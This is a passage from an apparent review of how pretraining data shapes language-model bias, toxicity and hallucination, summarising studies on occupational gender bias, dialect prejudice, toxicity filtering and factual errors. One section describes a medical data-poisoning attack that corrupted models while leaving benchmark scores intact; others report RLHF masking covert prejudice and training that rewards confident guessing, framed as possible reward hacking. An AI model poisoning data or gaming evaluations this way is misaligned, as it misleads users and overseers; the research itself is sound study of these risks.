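Some of that gap may have the same cause as in the image study. A sentence about a town's first woman mechanic adds to women's share in the corpus, but an opening such as "The mechanic is" doesn't specify a gender. The counting rules also differed. Thaler and colleagues counted gendered words in corpus sentences but classified each response as a whole, discarding any with words for both genders. They didn't rerun the test with openings taken from Dolma, so the evidence for amplification in text is suggestive.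 The evidence that OLMo inherited Dolma's occupational pattern is strong, because the two were closely correlated for every type of prompt and decoding setting.

### More women, in the same jobs

The base model's responses underrepresented women relative to Dolma, and post-training reversed this. Thaler and colleagues tested a version of OLMo 7B trained with SFT and an Instruct version trained with SFT and DPO. The table gives women's share of the responses minus their share in Dolma, in percentage points.

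| Sector | Base model | After SFT | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life and social science | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |
| Computing and mathematics | −5.7 | +18.5 | +46.6 |
| Cleaning | +2.7 | +11.2 | +29.3 |
| Construction and extraction | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
| Installation and repair | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |
| Average of all occupations | −8.5 | +10.5 | +27.1 |

The Instruct model was about as unbalanced as the corpus. On average, occupations were 25 points from an even split between men and women in Dolma, 35 in the base model, 21 after SFT and 25 in Instruct. In Instruct, women were the majority in many occupations. Their share had risen least in manual trades, so the ranking of occupations by women's share partly survived.

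Newer models show a similar pattern. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had OLMo 3 7B write short life stories about people in 15 occupations without stating their gender. The odds that the person in a story was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's odds after SFT, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

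Multiplying the odds by the same factor changes the share of women far more in some occupations than in others. If women were 40% of the base model's artists and 2% of its carpenters, odds 3.14 times as high would raise those shares to 68% and 6%. Post-training can therefore add many women overall and still leave nearly all carpenters male.

The fine-tuning data don't explain the increase. Gadhia and colleagues found that OLMo 3's SFT examples contained only 7.7% more words for women than for men, and that most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. Preference data may contribute, because Thaler and colleagues found less gender imbalance in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones in the older OLMo's DPO data. Both teams had to word their prompts differently for the base models, which can't follow instructions, so part of the jump after SFT may come from the wording. Gadhia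 and colleagues compared their results with US employment statistics, not with the pretraining corpus, so they measured a change during training rather than amplification.

Even with equal numbers of men and women, a model's stories could still treat them differently. When the prompt stated the person's gender, every stage of post-training made the stories about men more varied in content. Stories about women became only slightly more varied after SFT, with no significant gain after the later stages.

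Yahia and colleagues looked inside the models for traces of the original associations. They scrambled the word for the group in a sentence, such as "Italy", which weakened the preference for the stereotype. Then they restored the model's internal activations one point at a time to see where the preference came back. It came back at the same points before and after post-training. Activations copied from the base model into the post-trained model restored the preference about as well as the post-trained model's own.

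The strength of the preferences changed only modestly. For stereotypes about professions, it rose by 14% in OLMo 2 and 10% in Qwen2.5, and fell by 9% in Llama 3.2. Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers need to address bias during pretraining. But they didn't test a pretraining method designed to reduce bias, and their largest models had 13 billion parameters.

### Dialect prejudice behind polite answers

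A model can learn to describe a group favourably when a prompt names it and still judge its members harshly when the prompt identifies them only indirectly. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They showed each model a text in African American English or in standardised American English and asked about the writer without mentioning race. One text began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and its counterpart began "I am so happy".

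For GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, the five adjectives most strongly linked to African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". The same three were among the top five stereotypes of African Americans in surveys from 1933 and 1951. The models also matched writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and, in invented murder trials, chose the death penalty for them more often. Tests with Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text indicated that the models were not simply reacting to dialects or errors in general.

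When the researchers asked about African Americans directly, the answers were much more positive. The contrast was sharpest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. The strongest stereotypes these models expressed openly were all positive, while their strongest hidden ones were all negative. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that this training hides the prejudice without removing it. They infer that the stereotypes came from the training text, because people hold them too, but they did not measure a corpus, so their results can't show whether the models amplified them.

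Later work suggests that the problem is hard to train away. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and C., 2026) found more bias when a model judged tweets in the two dialects together than separately, and still more when the prompt named the dialects. Fine-tuning for equal treatment reduced the average gap when tweets were judged separately, but the improvement didn't hold consistently across traits in side-by-side comparisons. "Amplifies" in the title refers to the increase in bias from separate to side-by-side judgments, not from a corpus to a model's output.

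Another approach is to reduce bias before the final round of training. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) describes fine-tuning a model to be less biased on one task, then training it on another without further precautions. It reports that this can work for tasks such as hate speech detection and predicting occupations from short biographies. Steed and colleagues (2022) disagree in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*.

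Post-training can introduce bias of its own, so early fixes may not be enough. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Their scores matched human preferences about 4% less often on texts in African American English than on texts in what the researchers call White Mainstream English. The reward models often gave the African American English version of a text a lower score, and they scored replies in White Mainstream English higher even when the user had written in African American English. Training with such scores would push a model away from the dialect, even if its pretraining corpus had contained plenty of it.

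## How toxic text becomes toxic output

A model learns to write insults the same way it learns to call an engineer "he", by matching patterns in its corpus. Toxicity is harder to measure than pronoun use, which a program can count, so most of the evidence depends on automatic scorers.

### Two measures of toxic output

The most widely used test comes from Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took 100,000 sentences from an open replica of GPT-2's training corpus, with equal numbers from four ranges of toxicity score, and cut each sentence in half. The first half serves as the prompt. The model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, and Perspective API scores each one from 0 to 1. Two measures summarise the scores:

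- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

Neither measure gives the rate at which single continuations are toxic. If every continuation has the same chance *p* of being toxic, the chance that at least one of 25 is toxic is 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁵.

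| Chance that one answer is toxic | Chance of at least one toxic answer in 25 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 22% |
| 4.2% | 66% |
| 10% | 93% |
| 20% | 99.6% |

*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 4.2% of GPT-2's continuations of non-toxic prompts are toxic. Gehman and colleagues measured a toxicity probability of 48% for GPT-2 on such prompts, lower than the 66% the formula gives. The two studies may have used different prompts, but the formula also overstates the risk when some prompts are much more likely than others to produce toxic text. If a tenth of prompts led to toxic text 42% of the time and the rest never did, the average would still be 4.2%, but only 10% of prompts would ever produce a toxic continuation.

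Toxicity probability also changes little when the rate is high. Halving the rate from 20% to 10% lowers the probability only from 99.6% to 93%, so a method that works well can look weak on very provocative prompts.

### What early models wrote

Gehman and colleagues tested five models, all from 2020 or earlier. The table gives toxicity probability, with expected maximum toxicity in brackets.

| Model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
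|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 90% (0.78) | 60% (0.58) |
| GPT-2 | 88% (0.75) | 48% (0.51) |
| GPT-3 | 87% (0.75) | 50% (0.52) |
| CTRL, web style | 85% (0.73) | 50% (0.52) |
| CTRL, Wikipedia style | 82% (0.71) | 44% (0.49) |

The models also wrote toxic text without a prompt. GPT-2 had a 33% chance of producing at least one toxic text in 25 attempts. Within 100 attempts, the expected maximum toxicity score was above 0.5 for all five models.

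CTRL is a model that changes style according to a code at the start of the text. Its Wikipedia code made unprompted text much less toxic, but made little difference when the model was given a prompt. The paper presents this as surprising for a model "trained on just Wikipedia", but its own description shows that both sets of results come from the same model with different codes. The result therefore shows how strongly a prompt can override a style setting, and is not evidence about training on Wikipedia alone.

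To find where the toxicity came from, the researchers scored documents in GPT-2's training corpus and the open replica for toxicity. About 4.3% of documents in GPT-2's corpus scored 0.5 or more, although OpenAI had excluded links from a list of offensive Reddit communities. In the replica, 2.1% did. GPT-2's corpus included at least 40,000 documents shared on r/The_Donald, which Reddit had restricted, and 4,000 from r/WhiteRights, which it had banned. In the replica, toxic documents were more common on news sites with poor ratings for factual reliability, so filtering out unreliable sources would also remove some toxic text.

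The researchers then continued pretraining GPT-2 on about 150,000 documents from either the non-toxic or the toxic part of a balanced collection. The table shows toxicity probability.

| Version of GPT-2 | No prompt | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33% | 88% | 48% |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 9% | 59% | 23% |
| Further training on toxic text | 93% | 96% | 77% |
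| Original, with listed swearwords and slurs blocked | 27% | 81% | 43% |

A small amount of extra training text could make the output much more or much less toxic, and had a much larger effect than blocking words. Even after the model was trained on non-toxic text, most toxic prompts still led to at least one toxic continuation. Gehman and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised toxic text or that such text is harder to unlearn. A simpler possibility is that the model was still continuing abusive sentences in the same style, as pretraining trained it to do.

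A method called PPLM, which adjusts the model's internal activations as it writes, scored lower still, at 17% on non-toxic prompts. But PPLM was so slow that the researchers sampled only 10 continuations per prompt instead of 25. If all prompts were equally risky, 17% in 10 tries would correspond to about 37% in 25, worse than the 23% from further training.

### Removing toxic text before pretraining

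GPT-2 had already learned from toxic text before anyone tried to correct it. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of removing such text before training. They pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, varying the age, sources and filtering of the corpus. For the toxicity experiments, they removed documents from C4 and The Pile whose Perspective toxicity scores were above a cut-off, and they tested five cut-offs. They also tried C4's word list and an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

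They measured toxic output with RealToxicityPrompts. To measure how well the models recognised toxicity, they fine-tuned each one on labelled examples of hate speech and stereotypes and tested it on new examples. The last column shows the average relative change over four such tests, compared with the model trained on unfiltered C4.

| Text removed from C4 | Data left | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Change in recognition |
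|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (below 0.06) | 92% | 87.8% | 49.6% | +1.4% |
| None | 100% | 84.6% | 41.8% | 0 |
| Above 0.95 | 98% | 84.3% | 41.9% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | 81.1% | 40.3% | −0.9% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | 71.3% | 34.8% | −1.6% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | 65.2% | 30.0% | −1.8% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | 55.0% | 19.8% | −5.2% |
| Any document with a listed word | 79% | 74.7% | 31.8% | −1.8% |

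Filtering made models less likely to write toxic text and worse at recognising it. The 0.5 cut-off reduced toxicity probability by about a quarter but recognition by less than 2%. Recognition fell further at the 0.3 cut-off, with most of the loss on DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers. The score on its hardest part fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while the score on a test of offensive stereotypes fell from 91.2 to 89.4.

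The same pattern held for the Pile, but the filter had less effect. The 0.3 cut-off removed 40% of the data and lowered toxicity probability from 88.9% to 78.5% on toxic prompts and from 44.4% to 31.4% on non-toxic ones. Recognition fell by 2.7%.

The 0.5 cut-off removed 24% of C4, although Welbl and colleagues had found that only 0.6% of its documents scored that high. One likely reason for the difference is that Longpre and colleagues started with a version of C4 that still contained the documents with listed words. They also seem to have measured the share of text rather than the share of documents, since their word list removed 21% of the data, which matches the share of tokens that Dodge and colleagues reported. Measuring text gives a higher figure because toxic documents in C4 were 2.5 times as long as the average.

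Toxicity filtering also made the models worse at answering questions on unrelated subjects, by 2.0% at the 0.5 cut-off and 2.7% at 0.3. Longpre and colleagues suggest that this may be because the filters left less text, but losing what the removed documents contained is the more likely cause. All the models trained for the same number of steps, about 185 billion tokens according to the listed settings. Even with the strictest filter on C4, that is probably fewer than two passes over the remaining text, and Muennighoff and colleagues found that so little repetition does almost no harm.

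### Quality filters and toxic output

Longpre and colleagues also tested the quality classifier Google used for its PaLM model, which favours text resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. They used four cut-offs, which removed 9% to 54% of C4. Question answering improved by 0.7% to 2.5%, and recognition of toxicity by up to 1.8%, but average output toxicity, which includes a test with prompts about gender, race and religion, rose by 7% to 11%.

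The evidence for that rise is weak. The paper gives two sets of results for unfiltered C4, and on the gender, race and religion test they are 3.4% and 3.9%, a relative difference of more than 10%. Compared with the second set, the quality filters raised output toxicity by only 3% to 6%. An inverse filter that removed the best text also raised output toxicity. The results still show that this quality filter could not replace a harm filter.

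Books may be part of the reason, because in The Pile they score high for quality but also contain a lot of profanity and sex. Leaving them out lowered average output toxicity by 6.2% and toxicity recognition by 1.3%, while leaving out Wikipedia raised output toxicity by 4.2%.

Longpre and colleagues advise developers to prioritize recognizing toxic text during pretraining and to reduce toxic output afterwards. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) offers some support for this. It reports that post-trained models are consistently better than their base models at telling toxic sentences from harmless ones. Post-training usually lowers toxic output too, so developers don't always have to choose between better recognition and less toxic output.

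### Corpus share, context and model size

Output toxicity generally rises and falls with the toxic share of the corpus, but not in proportion. A model trained without the 39% of C4 that scored above 0.3 for toxicity still wrote something toxic for a fifth of non-toxic prompts. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) also found in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that more toxic pretraining data made base models more toxic, though easier to detoxify.

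*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that models wrote less toxic text when the prompt began with the address "en.wikipedia.org". The effect was stronger in models that had seen web addresses alongside their training documents. Such a model has learned which sites abuse tends to appear on, but it can still write abuse.

Toxic text may also contribute to bias. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes small models trained on text in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Dropping those sentences reduced bias significantly, while dropping the same number of harmless ones had a smaller effect. Rewriting the toxic sentences with a language model reduced bias only slightly, perhaps because that model introduced its own biases.

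Model size seems to matter much less. GPT-3 has more than a thousand times as many parameters as the GPT-2 version that Gehman and colleagues tested, yet the two models had almost identical toxicity scores. The comparison is more informative because OpenAI designed GPT-3's training data to resemble GPT-2's. But one comparison of two old models that also differ in other ways can't rule out an effect of size.

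### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent base models still readily continue toxic text, and post-training reduces this without eliminating it. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, compared two open models before and after post-training:

| Model | Toxic prompts, base | Toxic prompts, post-trained | Non-toxic prompts, base | Non-toxic prompts, post-trained |
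|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.8% | 62.8% | 20.3% | 2.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 99.5% | 79.3% | 21.7% | 4.7% |

The paper describes these percentages as average toxicity scores, which can't be right, because the average maximum score for the base Llama model on toxic prompts was only 0.84. The percentages are probably toxicity probabilities. Zhang and colleagues don't say how many continuations they sampled per prompt, so the figures can't be used to judge whether models have improved since 2020.

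The choice of prompts also complicates comparisons over time. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) uses only 1,199 "challenging" prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, because toxicity on the rest is already low. A high score on such a subset is weak evidence about ordinary use.

Later training can undo some of the improvement. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) studied post-trained models that developers had trained further to solve problems step by step. The study covered three methods of further training and used about 1,200 toxic prompts. The table shows expected toxicity under a neutral instruction and under one that forbids toxic text.

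| Model | Neutral instruction | Toxic text forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 17.7% | 13.5% |
| Fine-tuned on worked reasoning | 41.9% | 40.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 31.4% | 20.9% |
| Distilled from a stronger reasoning model | 20.3% | 13.8% |

The rise in toxicity appears only after reasoning training, so pretraining data can't explain it. The fine-tuned models also refused about three quarters of a set of factual questions and answered almost none correctly, so their toxicity may partly reflect general damage. The distilled models show that reasoning training doesn't have to raise toxicity much.

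These models have at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading deployed systems. Few toxicity results for those systems are public. Kini and colleagues found none in the developers' reports for several models, including OpenAI's o1 and Claude Opus 4.6.

### How far to trust the scores

Almost all of these results rely on Perspective or a similar classifier. Gehman and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with their own judgements and found 88% agreement on 100 web documents, but only 80% on 100 texts generated by GPT-2.

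Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. They cite evidence that it wrongly flags reclaimed slurs and replies that argue against hate, in addition to its familiar false alarms on African American English and on words such as "gay". It also misses hate that readers can recognise only from background knowledge, and it gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 but the same insult in English 0.97. A model can therefore lower its measured toxicity by not writing about gay people, or raise it by writing in a dialect.

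The scores are also hard to interpret as probabilities. Gehman and colleagues treated them that way, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective's developers calibrated them on a collection that was half toxic. On such a collection, a score of 0.9 means a text is nine times as likely to be toxic as harmless. If only 2% of a corpus is toxic, harmless texts outnumber toxic ones 49 to 1, so the odds that a text with the same score is toxic fall to 9 to 49, a probability of about 16%.

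Perspective has also changed over time. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Pozzobon and colleagues that rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version. After rescoring, 49% fewer prompts counted as toxic, and the ranking of 37 models on another benchmark also changed. A model's apparent improvement between two papers may therefore come from a change in the scorer.

Another problem is that Welbl and colleagues and Longpre and colleagues used Perspective both to filter the corpus and to grade the model. If Perspective misses veiled racism, the filter leaves it in the corpus and the test doesn't count it in the output. The C4 word list offers a partial check, because it doesn't depend on Perspective and still lowered the toxicity scores considerably. But Perspective tends to give swearwords high scores, so it and the word list may miss some of the same toxic text.

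Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but its last day is December 31, and Jigsaw is offering no help with moving to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have used Perspective to evaluate output and reduce harmful training data, according to a Jigsaw manager in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023). After it closes, nobody will be able to score new models in the same way. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million existing texts, so researchers can still compare other scorers with it.

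The alternatives have some of the same weaknesses. Detoxify, an open classifier trained on data that Jigsaw released, rates profanity as toxic whatever the writer's intent, according to its documentation. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) uses Detoxify both to grade models and to filter the training data for one of them. *TriEval* (2026) uses a language model to judge toxicity, to avoid depending on an outside service that can change. A judge model's verdicts depend on its version and instructions, so Hartmann and colleagues want researchers to disclose its settings and prompts. For new evaluations, they recommend human labels where possible, alone or alongside calibrated classifiers with downloadable parameters.

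## How web text contributes to false answers

Toxicity and quality filters both tend to miss falsehoods in polite, well-written text. When a model confidently states something false, researchers call it a hallucination, and the training text can contribute in several ways:

- The corpus may state a falsehood, which the model then repeats.
- It may state the true answer so rarely that the model never learns it.
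- It may contain so much junk that the model retains fewer of the useful facts.

The way developers train and test models is a separate cause, because it often rewards guessing.

### Falsehoods that people repeat

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people get wrong because of common misconceptions. One is whether coughing can stop a heart attack, and GPT-3 answered that it can help. Lin and colleagues call such an answer an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that is likely given the training text. A model that learns to predict that text well is therefore more likely to make the error.

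The best model tested, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, avoided false statements in 58% of its answers, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. These figures count "I don't know" as truthful. Only 21% of GPT-3's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

Larger models were generally less truthful. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 predicted seven years of bad luck, while a smaller version answered that the mirror would shatter. Larger models did better on similarly worded questions that involved no misconception, which suggests that they had learned the misconceptions from their training text. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) also classifies the result as unwanted imitation of the training text.

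Lin and colleagues dropped questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which left 437, and used that experience to write 380 more. The 58% therefore doesn't show how often the models err on ordinary questions. The models are also several years old, and post-training has since reduced errors of this kind, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

### How much false text it takes

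Even a falsehood that is rare on the web can affect a model. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced 0.001% of the training tokens in The Pile with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors, yet they did as well as uncorrupted models on standard benchmarks. A developer who chooses training data by benchmark scores, as Marin does, could therefore miss the damage.

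Such a small share probably matters because little of the corpus deals with any one medical subject. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* lists names of specific medications among the rarest medical terms in The Pile. If 0.001% of a corpus is about a certain drug, adding the same amount of misinformation about it makes half the text about that drug false. Alber and colleagues also checked models' answers against a database of medical relationships and caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

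Their experiment simulated a deliberate attack, so it doesn't measure how much misinformation an ordinary crawl contains. Mohri and colleagues briefly checked this alongside their filtering experiments. They took questions from four subjects in MMLU, the collection of exam questions, and searched Common Crawl for documents containing each question's keywords. GPT-5 mini then judged whether each document supported or refuted the correct answer. The table shows the average number of documents.

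| Subject | Support | Refute | Related, but neither | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 | 13.22 | 7.50 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 | 10.14 | 17.41 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 | 11.07 | 13.40 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 | 14.30 | 11.23 |

Supporting documents outnumbered refuting ones by at least 12 to 1. Mohri and colleagues conclude that actively harmful falsehoods are relatively rare in Common Crawl, but accept that a model trained on all of it may learn some inaccuracies.

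The check covers only four academic subjects, which the researchers chose partly because their keywords are rare, and few people spread myths about any of them. It has no questions about vaccines, diets or elections. One model made all the judgements, and most pages could be wrong on individual questions, which the averages would not show.

How often a model gives false answers depends on how it chooses its words and whether most pages on the topic are true. If a model's answers followed the ratio for medical genetics, about 8% of those that took a side would be wrong. Always choosing the most likely answer would remove these errors, because most of the pages are right. But the same method, which Lin and colleagues used, could produce the false answer every time if most pages repeat a popular myth.

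### Facts that appear only once

A base model would make things up even if every statement in its corpus were true. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

Their explanation links writing valid answers to recognising them. Suppose every question has *V* valid answers and *F* plausible false ones. A recognition test mixes answers from the true text with randomly chosen false ones, half of each. Any language model can serve as the judge: it accepts an answer if it gives that answer a probability above 1/*F*, and otherwise rejects it. If it misjudges a share *m* of the test, then the share of false answers among those it writes is at least

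2*m* − *V*/*F* − δ

- *m* is high when nothing distinguishes true answers from false ones, as with the birthdays of strangers.
- *V*/*F* is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model writes answers that it would accept and how often those answers occur in the text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large gap could lower its loss by making all those answers more likely or all of them less likely.

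The factor of 2 comes from the design of the test. Each false answer makes up 1/(2*F*) of the test, but if the model accepts it, the model writes it with a probability above 1/*F*, more than twice as much. If a calibrated model rejects true answers, it must still write rejected answers about as often as they occur in the text. The valid answers among them have a combined probability of at most *V*/*F*, because each has a probability of 1/*F* or less, so the rest must be false.

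For a birthday, *F* is 364, the number of wrong dates, and *V* is 2, for the right date and "I don't know." Suppose a corpus lacks the birthdays of a group of people, and the model gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. Since 1/365 is less than 1/364, the model rejects every date, including the right ones, and gets half the test wrong. It accepts nothing, so δ is 0. The formula gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

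A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but its calibration error δ is 1 if people writing about birthdays always give a date. It would predict text very badly, and pretraining optimises text prediction. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A system that looked up answers in a reliable database and declined to answer when it found none would never hallucinate.

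Real corpora contain some birthdays many times, others once and most never. To estimate how much is missing, Kalai and colleagues adapt a method of Alan Turing's. If 20 of a birdwatcher's last 100 sightings were of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in a corpus are the only mention of that person's birthday, about 20% of further statements from the same source will give a birthday that the corpus lacks and that a calibrated base model can only guess.

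The exact result assumes that each fact is random and has only one wording. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate is then no lower than

*s* − 2/*F* − (35 + 6 ln *n*)/√*n* − δ

where *n* is the number of training statements and *s* is the share of them that give a fact found nowhere else in the corpus. With *s* at 20% and δ at 0, the bound is only 7.7% for a million birthday statements, but 18.0% for 100 million. The simpler version of the result, that 20% single mentions mean at least 20% hallucinations, is therefore an approximation for large corpora. The bound is also close to the best possible one, because Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated method whose error rate at 100 million statements would very probably be no more than 20.1%.

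*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version that Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published in *Nature*, discusses where the bound does and doesn't help. Most country capitals appear so often that *s* is about zero, so the bound gives no minimum error rate, and models rarely get capitals wrong. References to books and articles also tend to appear many times, yet models have often made up false ones. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database.

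### Extensions of the argument in 2026

The bound applies to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which a model can learn only by seeing them, and not to facts that follow from rules, such as the product of two numbers. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) stresses this distinction and reports that simulations by Miao and Kearns support the predicted link between rarely repeated facts and hallucination.

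*Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of the bound on the hallucination rate in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) becomes uninformative once the corpus is large enough. A further assumption about how probable the facts are removes the dependence on corpus size. A calibrated model's hallucination rate is then roughly the probability that a fact is missing from the corpus, so more text helps only as far as it supplies missing facts.

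Making a model's output less varied doesn't always prevent hallucination either. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for some mathematically constructed collections of languages, the hallucination rate can't fall below a fixed level, however little the output varies. This worst-case result doesn't give a rate for any real model.

### Junk text and lost facts

A model can also fail to learn a fact that its corpus states many times. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained GPT-2-style models on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birth date and an employer. They generated the facts at random, so they could calculate how many bits a model had stored. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only about 1 bit per parameter after seeing each fact 100 times.

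The researchers then made seven eighths of the training text junk, namely biographies of 100 million other invented people. Each of these people came up so rarely that the models learned almost nothing about them. Training lasted eight times as long, so that each useful fact still appeared 100 times. The paper gives most of the results as ratios, which imply roughly these amounts:

| Training text | Times each useful fact appeared | Useful bits stored per parameter |
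|---|---|---|
| No junk | 100 | 1 |
| No junk | 1,000 | 2 |
| With junk | 100 | 0.05 |
| With junk | 300 | 0.3 |
| With junk | 600 | 0.7 |
| With junk | 1,000 | 0.8 |
| With junk, useful text labelled | 100 | 0.5 |
| With junk, useful text labelled | 300 | 1 |
| With highly repetitive junk | 100 | 1 |

When each fact appeared 100 times in training, junk data reduced the stored knowledge by a factor of up to 20. Allen-Zhu and Li report a reduction by a factor of only 1.3 at 1,000 appearances, but they compare that run with one that had 100 appearances and no junk. Compared with a run that had 1,000 appearances and no junk, the reduction is a factor of about 2.6.

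In the experiments with random strings and shuffled pages, junk seemed to do harm mostly by replacing better text. That can't explain these losses, because the useful facts appeared just as often as before. The losses probably occurred because the junk biographies, unlike spam or random strings, looked exactly like the useful text, so the model couldn't distinguish the two.

The results with labels support this explanation. When every useful biography began with a special token, the loss at 100 appearances shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. At 300 appearances, the model stored as much as it had from 100 without junk. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest putting a web address such as "wikipedia.org" before each page so that a model can learn which sites are rich in facts. However, the special token marked all of the useful text and none of the junk, while a real website often contains both.

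Highly repetitive junk, made from the biographies of just 1,000 people, did no harm, so a filter that removes only repetitive pages would miss the harmful kind. Allen-Zhu and Li's example of useless web text is the serial number of a random product. A catalogue can contain millions of serial numbers, all different and all in the same format as information that people need.

### Rewards for guessing

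Post-training can teach a model to answer "I don't know," but the usual tests discourage this. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for that answer, so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that reward models can learn human raters' preference for confident answers over hedged ones.

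For the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on four models with 4,326 short factual questions. Each model generated two answers to every question and declined to respond if it judged that they disagreed. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Correct, without safeguard | Correct, with safeguard | Wrong, without safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
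|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The safeguard cut wrong answers by about two thirds in three of the models and by a third in Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who compared models by accuracy alone would reject it. When the instructions explained how the test scored errors and refusals to answer, the safeguard raised all four models' scores.

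The experiment doesn't show how many of the original errors came from missing knowledge and how many from the incentive to guess. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but don't separate them by experiment. It proposes comparing obscure but real cases with unanswerable ones. A model can retrieve about equally little in both, but the honest answer differs.

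### What cleaner data could remove

None of these studies measures what share of hallucinations comes from each cause, so any percentage would be a guess. Cleaner data would probably help most with popular myths, some of which post-training already corrects, and with subjects that few pages discuss, such as rare drugs. But removing falsehoods requires checking facts, which quality filters don't do.

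Removing junk should help a model retain facts that are uncommon but not extremely rare. Labels and longer training can also recover much of the knowledge lost to junk. But in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, showing the model each fact 1,000 times with junk took 80 times as much training as showing it 100 times without junk.

Cleaning can't add facts that a corpus lacks, and it can make other facts rarer or remove them entirely. Suppose a corpus gives each of a million birthdays on two separate pages, and a filter removes half of all pages regardless of whether their facts are correct. About 250,000 of the birthdays disappear, and another 500,000 are left with a single mention. Quality filters often remove far more than half.

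Kalai and colleagues argue that removing errors from the corpus and adding examples of "I don't know" would not resolve most hallucinations, since their bound already assumes error-free text and allows for such examples. Cleaner data could therefore prevent many repeated misconceptions but few invented details. A model needs to search for a birthday missing from its corpus to answer correctly, and it has to respond "I don't know" if the search fails.

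## Why post-training may leave pretrained behaviour in place

Base models pick up insults, stereotypes and misconceptions from the web, but most people only ever use models that have been through post-training. If post-training removed all of this cheaply, developers would have little reason to worry about noise in the corpus. The argument that they should worry has three steps:

1. Pretraining on noisy text gives a model unwanted behaviour.
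2. Post-training suppresses that behaviour without erasing it.
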